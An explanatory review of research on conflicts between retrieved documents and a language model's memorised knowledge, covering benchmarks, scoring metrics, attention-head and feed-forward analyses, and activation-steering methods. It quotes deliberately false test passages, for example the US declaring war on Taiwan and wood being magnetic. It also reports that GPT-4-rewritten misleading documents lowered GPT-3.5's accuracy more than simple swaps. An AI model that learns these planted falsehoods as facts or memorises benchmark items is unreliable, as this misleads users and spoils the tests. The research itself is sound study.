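# Steering language models to follow supplied documents or their own memory when the two conflict

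## Retrieved documents, memorised knowledge and how their conflicts are measured

A large language model learns by predicting text, and in the process it stores many facts in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this store parametric knowledge, or the model's memory. Contextual knowledge is the content of any text that someone puts in the model's prompt, such as a contract, a web page or an encyclopaedia entry. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component automatically finds documents relevant to the user's question, and the system adds them to the prompt before the model writes its answer. The operator can then keep the documents current without retraining the model.

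A knowledge conflict occurs when a retrieved document and the model's memory give different answers. *ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) uses the chief executive of Starbucks as an example. A model whose training ended before Brian Niccol took the job has an earlier name in its weights, and it may still give that name when the prompt contains an article naming Niccol. Here the document is right and the memory is out of date, but the reverse can easily happen. Searches also return old pages, rumours and text planted to mislead, and a model that follows whatever it retrieves will repeat those too.

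Several interventions can push a model toward the supplied document or its own memory while it runs. Some add a vector to the model's internal activations or edit specific parts of the network, and others change how the model picks each next word. Instructing the model to rely on the document takes less effort than these interventions, while further training takes more. Comparing these methods requires a way to tell which source an answer came from.

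Tests of these conflicts usually alter a document so that it supports a false answer, then check whether the model gives that answer or the one it memorised. If document and memory agreed, a correct answer could have come from either. These tests measure context faithfulness, which means answering as the supplied document does, whether or not the document is true. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from factuality, which is agreement with the world. A model gets full marks by repeating every inserted falsehood. That is appropriate for a system that summarises a client's files but not for one that answers medical questions from the open web, so a high score is not in itself a reason to choose a model.

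### The parts of the network that the methods act on

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer takes it as input and adds something to it.

Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads, of which each layer has many, carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. They are the only route by which the contents of a document can reach the position where the answer begins. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time and cannot look back at the document, so anything new that they contribute has to come from their weights. In the notation of Anand and colleagues, slightly simplified, one layer performs two additions:

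x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of all attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + feed-forward(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the model picks the next token from those. In the Starbucks case, the first token of "Niccol" and the first token of the earlier name each have a logit, and every method that shifts the answer from one name to the other has to change the gap between the two logits.

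The remaining idea is a direction in activation space. An activation is a list of numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Suppose a researcher averages the activations at one layer over many prompts on which the model follows the document, then subtracts the same layer's average over prompts on which it answers from memory. The result is a direction pointing from answering from memory towards following the document. Earlier work had found that some behaviours correspond roughly to directions of this sort. If that holds here, adding the direction to the residual stream should make the model more likely to follow the document.

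### How the tests plant a conflict

The most widely used test, NQ-Swap, comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). It is built from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. A program selects questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. It then replaces every occurrence of that answer in the passage with another entity of the same type, drawn from the dataset's other answers. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, the original passage names Germany, and the altered one has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in April 1917. A model faithful to the passage answers "Taiwan". NQ-Swap has about 4,000 items, according to *AdaCAD* (2024).

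Automatic replacement makes some passages less fluent and their intended answers harder to identify. When Longpre and colleagues graded a sample by hand, they judged 84% of the same-type replacements fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. A human reader identified the intended answer in 82% of altered passages, compared with 91% of originals. A perfect score on such data is probably unattainable and perhaps undesirable.

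Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, examined the inconsistencies that name-swapping leaves in a passage. In a passage on the lingerie company Victoria's Secret, the swap turns the founder Roy Raymond into Patrick Denham but leaves his wife as Gaye Raymond, and a later sentence still has "Raymond" embarrassed in a department store. They found such mismatches in 27.5% of the swapped passages they checked. Their replacement, MacNoise, has GPT-4 rewrite the passage, so that the founder becomes John Thompson, his wife becomes Gaye Thompson, and the anecdote changes to match. The better prose seems to make the passages more misleading. When 35% of the retrieved documents carried a simple name swap, GPT-3.5's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 50.4% to 22.7%; with GPT-4's rewrites instead, it fell to 16.0%.

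ConFiQA comes from Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, a paper whose main subject is a fine-tuning method. They took facts from the database Wikidata about the subjects of heavily visited Wikipedia pages, so that any model would have strong memories of them. GPT-4 wrote a true description around each fact, and a program then replaced the key entity along with its aliases and word forms. The benchmark has three parts of 6,000 items each:

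- **QA** asks for a single fact, which the passage has wrong. In one example that Anand and colleagues print, the passage makes the basketball player Kyle Korver a center, and the question asks what position he plays.
- **MR** (multi-hop reasoning) needs a chain of two to four facts, one of them altered. An item of this shape asks for the currency of the country where GB News originated. The passage correctly places the channel in the United Kingdom and then gives that country's currency as the Swedish krona.
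- **MC** (multi-conflicts) alters every fact in the chain. One question asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. The passage makes Moore American and makes Željko Komšić president of the United States.

The faithful answer to the Bobby Moore question is Komšić, and the answer from memory is Charles III. A model could also accept the false citizenship but reject the false president and reply "Joe Biden", which matches neither of the two responses that Bi and colleagues wrote for the item.

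FaithEval contains 4,900 problems in three tasks. In the first, the passage lacks the answer, and in the second, two passages disagree with each other. Only the third, the counterfactual task, bears on memory, because its passages contradict elementary science. To build it, Ming and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from a grade-school science exam, picked a wrong option at random and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of fabricated evidence for it. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, the passage says that wood is magnetic and cites centuries of observation and Scandinavian shipbuilders. The prompt tells the model to use only the information in the passage, and people who read the passages found the intended answer 95% of the time.

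Memo Trap (MemoTrap in later papers) tests whether a model can follow an instruction that conflicts with a memorised string of words. It involves no supplied document. The task was a winning entry in a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). In the example from the contest's announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the model is told to write a quote ending in the word "heavy" and given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The correct continuation is "heavy", but the memorised one is "fonder". There are 936 such items, and human checkers agreed with the official answer on every one they sampled. Doing well on Memo Trap shows that a method can weaken rote continuation, but doesn't establish that it makes a model read documents more carefully.

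### Counting the answers

The basic scores come from Longpre and colleagues. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage, ran the model again with the altered one, and sorted the answers into three bins. The substituted-answer rate, P_s, is the share that give the altered document's answer. The original-answer rate, P_o, is the share that give the memorised one. Everything else goes into a bin they called "other". They then combined P_s and P_o into a single figure:

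M_R = P_o / (P_o + P_s)

The memorization ratio is the share of answers that came from memory, among those that match either the model's memory or the supplied document. Later authors also interpret it as a measure of a model's tendency not to update its answer. It is unrelated to the MR part of ConFiQA.

What counts as a match varies between papers. In *ContextFocus*, a response counts if it contains the relevant name. But when asked who wrote the score for *Titanic* and given a passage that credits John Williams, Llama 3.1 8B replied that it was James Horner and not John Williams. The reply contains both names, so it would match either answer. Bi and colleagues therefore do not credit a response with the document's answer if it negates that answer or also gives the original one. They write P_c for this stricter count, and Anand and colleagues apply a similar rule under the name P_s. The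 rule is right for measuring faithfulness, but it also counts a reply that warns the user about an error in the document as a failure.

Other papers require an exact match. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, report EM_C, the share of responses identical to the document's answer, and EM_M, the share identical to the memorised one. Exact match misses answers that are surrounded by extra words. On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, Llama 2 7B gave the document's answer 61.5% of the time, but only 0.5% of its responses matched that answer exactly. To set a short answer format, Zhao and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt. The examples use unaltered passages, so they don't show the model which source to follow in a conflict. For a steering method, EM_C comes from a run steered toward the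 document and EM_M from a separate run steered toward memory, so the two figures need not add up to any particular total and M_R can't be calculated from them.

A worse flaw of M_R is that it ignores the "other" bin. Anand and colleagues compared their steering method, ContextFocus, with the fine-tuned Context-DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. The figures below are percentages for the chains with one altered fact, under a prompt that already directs the model to the passage. The "neither" column is 100 − P_s − P_o.

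| Method | P_s | P_o | Neither | M_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-DPO | 59.80 | 20.67 | 19.53 | 25.68 |
| ContextFocus | 48.93 | 14.87 | 36.20 | 23.30 |

The steering method scores better than fine-tuning on M_R even though it gave the document's answer 11 points less often. Its M_R is 14.87 / (14.87 + 48.93), or about 23%, against nearly 26% for fine-tuning. The ratio is lower because answers from memory fell by a larger proportion than answers from the document. M_R leaves out responses matching neither source, which rose from about one in five with fine-tuning to more than one in three with steering.

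The ratio can also mislead about a single model. On the part of ConFiQA that alters every fact, GPT-4o gave the memorised answer in 30.3% of cases and the document's in 1.6%, and about two thirds of its responses matched neither. Yet its M_R is 94.8%, which looks like near-total reliance on memory. P_s and P_o are therefore worth reading together, with M_R as a supplement at most.

Some recent papers use different measures and tests. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, score short answers with token-level F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the expected one. They also test every method on ordinary passages, where document and memory usually agree, because an intervention that helps with altered text may introduce errors into answers that were already right. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses no false contexts. It pairs each question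 with one context that contains the needed evidence and another that lacks it. A faithful model answers when the evidence is present and abstains when it is missing, and a correct answer without evidence suggests that the model drew on memory. This test is closer to the ordinary use of a RAG system, but it cannot show what a model does when the document is wrong.

### How often models answer from memory

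Published base rates for answering from memory range from almost never to most of the time. At the low end, Zhao and colleagues write that most models choose memory in fewer than 10% of conflicts, citing *ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *ConflictBank* itself makes the looser claim that, with one contradicting document in the prompt, M_R was below 50% for all twelve models. The single-digit figures it prints are for Llama 2 70B: 9.45% for plain misinformation, 7.77% for documents about a later date and 3.73% for documents about a different entity with the same name. Before any steering, the models Zhao and colleagues tested gave memorised answers in 22% to 27% of responses on NQ-Swap and 17% to 22% on MacNoise.

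ConFiQA gives much higher figures. These are for its single-fact questions, in per cent, without any of the interventions under study:

| Model | Document's answer | Memorised answer | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 25.6 | Bi and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B (v0.2) | 39.3 | 40.5 | Bi and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 44.3 | Bi and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 32.6 | 38.3 | Bi and colleagues |
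| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.4 | 48.3 | Bi and colleagues |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 43.3 | Bi and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 12.1 | 56.7 | Bi and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B (v0.3) | 58.9 | 22.9 | Anand and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.3 | 36.3 | Anand and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 32.3 | Anand and colleagues |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the tests are built. ConflictBank makes the model choose among four option letters, so it cannot object to the document or mention both answers. Two of its three kinds of conflict are also not quite contradictions. A document about who will head a company in 2035 is compatible with knowing who heads it now, and so is a document about another person of the same name. Su and colleagues in effect confirmed this in a further experiment that put one document for each side in the prompt. When the question specified the year or person, Llama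 3 70B's M_R dropped from 67.52% to 8.31%. ConFiQA, by contrast, asks about famous subjects, where memory is strongest, and makes plainly false claims about them. The choice of questions does not explain ConflictBank's low figures, because Su and colleagues kept only facts that the model already knew, which should have raised the share of answers from memory.

The number of documents and whether they agree also affect which answer a model gives. In ConflictBank, adding a second document that supported the model's memory raised M_R above 50% for every model. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gave a system many passages and varied the proportion that were altered. With a quarter of them altered, the system gave the original answer 67% of the time and the substitute 10%; with all of them altered, it gave the original answer 0% of the time and the substitute 68%.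 The answers to those questions did not occur in the training set, which makes memory weaker to begin with. By contrast, the models that Longpre and colleagues had trained a year earlier each read a single passage, and one trained on news questions returned the memorised answer up to 75% of the time.

Prompt wording also affects the results. On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, the opinion-and-instruction prompt from the M_R comparison above raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of document answers from 35% to 70%, with no other change. Two papers that report a "base" rate under different prompts are therefore measuring different quantities. This may explain part of the gap between the two Mistral rows, which also differ in model version.

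Evidence on model size is mixed. Longpre and colleagues found that M_R rose with size in the T5 family, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models rely more on what they learned in training. Yet Llama 3.1 70B follows the document more often than the 8B version in the table, and M_R fell as models grew in ConflictBank's two-document condition. FaithEval ranked 18 models on false science passages. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, came first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet second, while GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo came last. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly with no passage, but gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time when shown a false one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also ranked near the top without passages, so a model can know the answers well and still follow the document. The difference more likely comes from how developers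 trained their models to treat supplied text, though none of these studies tests that.

Newer open models still show the gap. In October 2026 Lee and colleagues reported average scores for six of them, four from the Qwen3 family plus Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. With plain sampling, the models averaged 56.9 F1 on NQ-Swap, compared with 76.0 on the same questions with unaltered passages. They averaged 63.6% on FaithEval's counterfactual task. The closed models in all these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed too much to extrapolate safely to the closed models of 2026. Another reason to study steering on open models is that it requires access to activations, which commercial interfaces do not normally expose. Most studies of steering and competing decoding methods use open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and most of the results are for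 models with 7 to 9 billion.

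## What inside the network decides between document and memory

With an open model, researchers can record the activations between the prompt and the first word of the answer to see whether a conflict is detectable before the model answers. They can also alter those activations to find out which components make each answer more likely. Neither method fully explains how the unaltered model chooses.

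### Detecting a conflict before the answer begins

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations without changing the model. To look for conflicts with probes, Zhao and colleagues prepared some prompts with passages that agreed with the model's memory and others with passages that contradicted it. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first token of its answer. For each layer they fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation into a probability that the passage conflicts with memory. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

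In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the probes distinguished the two kinds of prompt best in the middle layers. In a preliminary study by the same group, *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024), probes on the earliest layers of Llama 3 8B did no better than chance on NQ-Swap. Performance began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at layer 14 of 32, with an accuracy of about 90%.

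The group trained a second probe, using only prompts that contained a conflict, to predict whether the model would give the document's answer or the memorised one. This probe performed best at layer 16, and Zhao and colleagues infer that the model selects a source after it detects the conflict. The order of the two probes' peaks fits that account, but a peak marks where information is easiest to extract, which may not be where the network uses it. From about layer 20, the residual stream was more skewed when the model was about to follow the document, with a few large entries and many small ones. The group leaves the reason open.

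A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information in a simple form, but not that later layers use it. It can also leave doubt about what the information is. In the conflict experiment, every passage in one class had been altered. Name-swapping leaves traces, such as the mismatched surnames that Hong and colleagues found, so a classifier could learn to recognise edited text without detecting anything about the model's memory. The group also ran probes on the more consistent passages of MacNoise, but GPT-4's writing style may be recognisable there. A cleaner control would use altered passages about subjects the model knows nothing about, where a true conflict probe should find no conflict. The second probe is less affected by this problem because both of its classes contain altered passages.

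### Memory heads and context heads

Attention heads only move information between positions, so it is not obvious how one could supply a memorised fact. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how this happens in GPT-2 XL. They told the model that the capital of France is Rome, then asked it for the capital of France. They disabled parts of the network in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. Feed-forward layers mattered mostly near the start of the network, and attention at the last token mostly in the middle and late layers.

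Jin and colleagues then blocked the last token's attention to particular words. On prompts that the model answered with "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made that answer more likely, and blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made it less likely. The likely explanation is that early feed-forward layers add stored facts about France to the residual stream at the word "France", and some later heads carry the capital from there to the end of the prompt. Jin and colleagues call these memory heads, and they call the heads that carry "Rome" to the same place context heads. They locate the conflict where the outputs of the two kinds of head meet.

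Their method, PH3, scores each head and disables those that push towards the unwanted answer. To score a head's contribution to the document's answer, it uses a technique called path patching:

1. Run the model on the conflict prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Replace "Rome" with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the model again and record the outputs.
3. Run the original prompt once more, holding every head at its output from step 1 except the head under test, which receives its output from step 2.

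The score, averaged over many prompts, is

score = [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in step 1 − [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in step 3

A head with a high score promotes the document's answer, and one with a negative score suppresses it. To make the model follow documents, PH3 disables the lowest-scoring heads by setting their outputs to zero. To make the model follow its memory, PH3 uses a similar score for the memorised answer to choose which heads to disable. In both cases it uses a development set to choose how many.

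Jin and colleagues tested PH3 on eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. On questions about capitals, it raised the average share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7% when used to favour memory, and raised the share of context-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8% when used to favour the context. Heads chosen using questions about capitals also shifted answers about official languages, countries and continents.

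PH3's advantage over a plain instruction depends on whether the model is steered toward the document or its memory, and on how the false claim is presented. With a one-sentence claim, Llama 2 7B gave the document's answer 97.4% of the time under PH3 and 96.6% of the time when told to use the context. Telling it to use its memory produced memorised answers only 36.0% of the time, compared with 98.1% under PH3. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the claims as short documents, the unedited model followed them only 4.0% of the time. Telling it to use the context did not help (2.2%), but PH3 raised the rate to 73.4%.

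On a more realistic task, 1,000 Natural Questions items with five retrieved passages each, recall improved by an average of only 6.2%. Jin and colleagues warn that the disabled heads may serve other functions, and they did not test how disabling them affects the model's general abilities. PH3 also needs examples from the target task. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of techniques for changing how models use context, includes its own version of PH3 and tunes the number of disabled heads separately for each dataset and direction.

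Some attention heads that push a model towards its memorised answer may not retrieve that answer. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favoured the false answer on 96% of them. "Redefine" can be read as an instruction to accept the claim, which may account for part of that figure. The researchers calculated how much each head's output changed the logits of the true and false answers. Two of the model's 144 heads accounted for about 70% of the total push towards the true answer. Both attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit, but did little or nothing to raise the logit of "Apple" directly.

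Disabling the two heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these heads' attention from the last token to the false answer by five, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%. These heads suppress copying, and the model gives the true answer when other components have already supplied it.

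This account may fit older models better than newer ones. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B but found that the heads in Llama 3.1 8B were far less specialised.

### Heads that carry both answers

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether a head keeps its role when the document changes. They presented each falsehood in two forms. The short form is one sentence stating, for example, that the capital of France is Beijing. The long form adds a supporting paragraph about Beijing's culture and its place at the centre of French life.

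In Gemma 2B, Li and colleagues found the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer on short prompts. On long prompts, removing two of those four lowered that probability. For example, removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the false capital by 0.13 when the claim was a sentence and lowered it by 0.17 when the claim was a paragraph. A label such as "memory head" therefore describes what a head does on one kind of prompt. They conclude that influential heads contribute to both answers, in proportions that depend on what earlier layers pass to them, and call this superposition.

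Superposition also makes edits interfere with one another. On the long prompts, the model gave the true capital a probability of 0.03 without any edits. Disabling the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and disabling the top three raised it to 0.24. But disabling the top ten raised it to only 0.14, even though disabling each one alone helped.

Li and colleagues explain the interference with a toy transformer that has two layers and one head in each. The first head records at each position which token came just before it. The second head uses that record to find the document's answer and copy it, but its weights also store facts about the subject of the question. Call its attention scores for the document's answer and the subject a_doc and a_mem, and call the strengths with which it writes the copied answer and the stored fact w_doc and w_mem. Attention grows with the exponential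 of the score, so the memorised answer wins when

exp(a_mem) × w_mem > exp(a_doc) × w_doc

They also show that ordinary training can produce a second head of this kind in a simplified version of the model. If the document's side of the inequality is much larger, both heads look like context heads, and a method such as PH3 would disable both to bring back the memorised answer. But once the first head is disabled, the second can no longer find the document's answer and supplies the stored fact instead, so disabling both removes the answer the method was meant to recover.

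Their method, JuICE (short for Just Run Twice), handles this as follows:

1. **Choose the heads.** Scale each head's output up or down on a set of just four examples. Keep only heads that never work against the desired answer under any type of prompt, and take the best five or ten, depending on the size of the model.
2. **Run the model unedited.** Save the outputs of the chosen heads.
3. **Run the same prompt again.** Add a scaled copy of each saved output to the head's new output. The scale is positive for heads that help and negative for heads that hurt.

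For a head that hurts, the output in the second run is

new output − k × saved output

where k is a positive number that the researchers tune on validation data. In the toy model, the second head's saved output contains the document's answer, while its new output contains the stored fact. The subtraction removes the first of these and leaves the fact in place. Each correction comes from the unedited run, the condition under which the researchers measured the head's effect, so earlier edits cannot change it.

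The table shows the percentage of true answers from Llama 3 8B, averaged over six kinds of fact. Li and colleagues chose JuICE's attention heads using only facts about world capitals.

| Method | No false claim | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.7 | 70.1 | 3.7 |
| PH3, with 200 examples | 80.7 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
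| One-run version of JuICE | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| JuICE | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

The second run adds 7 points for false sentences and 11 for false paragraphs. In Gemma 2B, it adds 16 and 21. The one-run version already achieves much of the improvement over PH3 on paragraphs, so that part probably comes from choosing heads that work across different prompts.

The results are less impressive when the aim is to follow the document. On NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B gave the document's answer 18.5% of the time unedited, 33.4% with an instruction and 35.3% with JuICE. Context-aware decoding, which compares the model's predictions with and without the document, reached 34.7%. JuICE has a much larger lead on Memo Trap, especially on the part about proverb endings (75.4%, against 33.1% for context-aware decoding). But Li and colleagues had used proverb endings to choose the heads for following the document,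 and Memo Trap contains no documents. They also used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so the instruction might well do better on the chat versions that most RAG systems use.

### Switching off feed-forward layers

If memorised facts sit mainly in the feed-forward layers, another option is to weaken those layers directly. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, tried this with Llama 3 8B Instruct. A feed-forward layer contains thousands of units, and they counted a unit as active when its value was above zero. For each layer they averaged the share of active units over all the tokens of an answer, and then compared answers that contradicted the passage with answers that agreed with it:

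activation gap = average share active in unfaithful answers − average share active in faithful answers

The gap was small in most layers but clearly positive in a band from the middle towards the end of the network. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B had a similar band, typically between 60% and 85% of the way through. ParamMute selects the eight layers with the largest gaps and multiplies their feed-forward activations by a number λ between 0 and 1. The best setting was 0, which switches off the feed-forward part of a quarter of the model's 32 layers. Attention in those layers still works, and the residual stream still carries earlier information past them.

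The way Huang and colleagues labelled the answers leaves some doubt about what the gap measures. They asked the model each question five times without the passage and kept the majority answer if it appeared at least three times. GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus then judged whether this answer contradicted the passage. The "unfaithful" group therefore consists of questions that the model answers wrongly from memory, so the extra activity in those layers could partly reflect wrong or difficult recall.

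Switching the layers off gives better evidence. It made the unfaithful answers less probable, so the layers help produce them. The effect on faithful answers is unclear because the paper's appendix describes it in two incompatible ways, as an increase in probability and as a slight decrease.

After suppressing the layers, ParamMute trains an added module to make the model rely on the document. Its training loss is

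loss = 0.5 × L₁ + 0.5 × L₂

L₁ = −log P(answer | question, document)

L₂ = max(0, γ − log P(answer | question, document) + log P(answer | question))

L₁ rewards the right answer when the document is present. L₂ is zero only when the document raises the log-probability of that answer by at least a preset margin γ, so it penalizes a model that could answer almost as well without the document. This step makes the full method a hybrid of run-time editing and fine-tuning.

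Huang and colleagues built a new test, CoFaithfulQA, from six existing question-answering collections. It uses unaltered passages and keeps only questions on which the model's memory is consistently wrong, so a model that follows the document also gives the correct answer. These are the average percentages over the six collections:

| Version of the model | Document's answer | Memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
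| Unedited | 63.37 | 10.89 |
| Suppression only | 68.57 | 6.32 |
| Training only | 69.47 | 7.01 |
| Suppression and training | 69.54 | 6.18 |

Suppression achieves most of the improvement without any training, which is encouraging for run-time methods. After training, suppression barely increases the share of answers from the document, though it still reduces memorised answers by 0.8 points.

On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, the full ParamMute method raised the share of answers from the document from 26.24% to 81.20%. KAFT, which fine-tunes the model on counterfactual passages, scored slightly higher at 82.04% and also led on the other two parts of the benchmark. ParamMute gave fewer memorised answers on all three parts.

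The choice of layers matters, but less than the theory might suggest. With training included, switching off randomly chosen feed-forward layers still gave 67.65% document answers on CoFaithfulQA, and suppressing attention instead gave 68.35%. Switching off the earliest feed-forward layers gave only 62.29%. When Huang and colleagues suppressed ten layers instead of eight, the share of document answers fell sharply. They suspect that the additional layers do work other than storing facts.

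These results don't fully match the work on attention heads. Jin and colleagues found that disabling late feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL had little or no effect on the answer. The studies used different models and questions, and memorised answers probably reach the output by more than one route.

### Whether the unedited model uses these directions

An edit can change an answer by pushing the activations in ways that never occur in normal use. Its success then shows that the network is sensitive to the edit, but not that the network relies on the same direction without it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, designed an experiment to distinguish this sensitivity from normal reliance.

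Shih and colleagues kept a false claim fixed and varied how authoritatively the prompt presented it. A high-authority prompt states that the grass is definitely purple, and a low-authority prompt reports an unverified rumour that it is. Each prompt then asks what colour the grass is, and the researchers compare the logits of twelve colours. In one set of prompts, Qwen2.5 7B chose the claimed colour 90% of the time under high authority and 14% of the time under low authority. The researchers call this difference the authority gap.

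The direction for authority, s, is the average activation under high authority minus the average under low authority, scaled to length one. Both averages come from separate prompts in which the context and the model's memory agreed. Because these prompts contain no conflict, s cannot simply reflect which source the model followed. Adding a multiple of the unscaled difference at one layer made Qwen follow the claim on 76% of low-authority prompts, up from 14%. Subtracting it reduced the share for high-authority prompts from 90% to 6%.

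This is ordinary steering, and it leaves the original question open. The stricter test uses only values that arise in unedited runs. For an activation h, the coordinate z = s · h measures how far h extends along the authority direction. Given a matched pair of prompts, one with low authority (L) and one with high authority (H), the edit is

h_L′ = h_L + (z_H − z_L) s

The low-authority activation receives the coordinate of its high-authority partner, and every other component stays the same. Shih and colleagues also made the reverse swap. They repeated the edit at eight layers in a single run, because a swap at one layer had a smaller effect. If p is the share of prompts on which the model follows the claim, and p′ is that share after the swap, then

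gap closure = [(p_L′ − p_L) + (p_H − p_H′)] / (p_H − p_L)

The swaps closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5 7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B, while swaps along random directions closed almost none of it. These percentages add the shifts in both groups but divide by the gap only once, so a swap that made each group behave exactly like the other would score 200%. On average, each swap therefore moved behaviour about 34%, 28% and 15% of the way across the gap in the three models. The direction affects the choice, but most of authority's influence does not seem to depend on it.

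The evidence is also strongest for Qwen. Its effect was about seven times that of the best control direction built to resemble the model's natural variation. For Llama the ratio was only 1.2, and for OLMo the difference was marginal, although both did better against a second type of control.

Shih and colleagues then added more directions in Qwen. On colour questions about new subjects, the average movement per swap rose from 33% of the gap with one direction to 69% with two and 84% with four. They repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, so that "high" and "low" no longer corresponded to the prompts' actual authority. The shuffled version matched or beat the real one in all 99 trials with two directions and in 66 of 99 with four. The extra directions affect answers, but the experiment is no evidence that they represent authority.

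The second task was to identify what objects are made of. On this task, swapping values along the direction learned from colours closed only about 9% of the gap, compared with 57% along a direction learned from materials. On the colour task, the materials direction closed 21% and the colours direction 74%. Keeping the materials direction but inserting values from the colour prompts closed 68%. Average high and low values worked about as well as values from individual prompts. The two tasks thus seem to share a rough scale of authority, but each needs its own direction, so it makes sense to estimate the direction on the task where it will be used.

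These are toy questions with one-word answers, and the false context is a short claim with a stated level of authority. A retrieved document is longer, and its reliability is often implicit. The results show what can go wrong when researchers interpret a steering direction, but they are weak evidence about how well steering will transfer to a RAG system.

Another experiment in the same study also shows the limits of probes. Shih and colleagues found that a direction learned on questions about either states or countries separated high from low authority almost perfectly on the other set. Yet swapping values along that direction at any single one of Qwen's 28 layers had a negligible effect on which source it chose. Repeated swaps across layers might still have an effect.

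## Adding a steering vector to the model's activations

Shih and colleagues edited activations to learn how the network chooses a source. The same kind of edit can also control a working system. An operator computes one vector in advance and adds it every time the model answers. Most versions follow the same recipe:

1. **Pair the prompts.** Write two versions of each question, one that leads the model to use a document and one that leaves it to its memory.
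2. **Average the difference.** At each layer, average the activations at the last token over each set of prompts, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the steering vector v.
3. **Choose a layer.** Middle layers usually work best.
4. **Choose a strength.** Try several values of a multiplier m on held-out questions.
5. **Add the vector at run time.** In every later run, replace the activation h at the chosen layer with

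h′ = h + m v

Adding v leaves the model's weights unchanged, and setting m to zero restores the original model. The same v is used for every question, so it contains no information about Starbucks or Brian Niccol. It can only change how the later layers use information already in the prompt and the weights.

### A knob with two settings

An early version of this method learned its direction by optimisation instead of averaging. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on prompts containing a false passage, a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. If the passage gives London as the capital of France, the right answer is "Paris" when the model is told to ignore the context and "London" when it is told to use it. Their score, pair accuracy, gives credit only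 when the model gets both answers right.

Because the two prompts in a pair differ only in the instruction, the researchers could trace where it takes effect by copying the attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, but the document's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. They infer that the middle layers record which source to use and that later layers retrieve the answer.

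They then looked for a single direction u, of length one, at layer 16. For each pair of prompts they replaced one run's coordinate along u with the other's, and they adjusted u until this swap switched the answer as reliably as possible. To steer the model without any instruction, they set the coordinate to a constant:

h′ = h − (u · h) u + c u

Here c is 6 to favour the document and −6 to favour memory. Every prompt ends up at the same point along the direction wherever it started, whereas plain addition pushes a prompt that is already at the document end even further.

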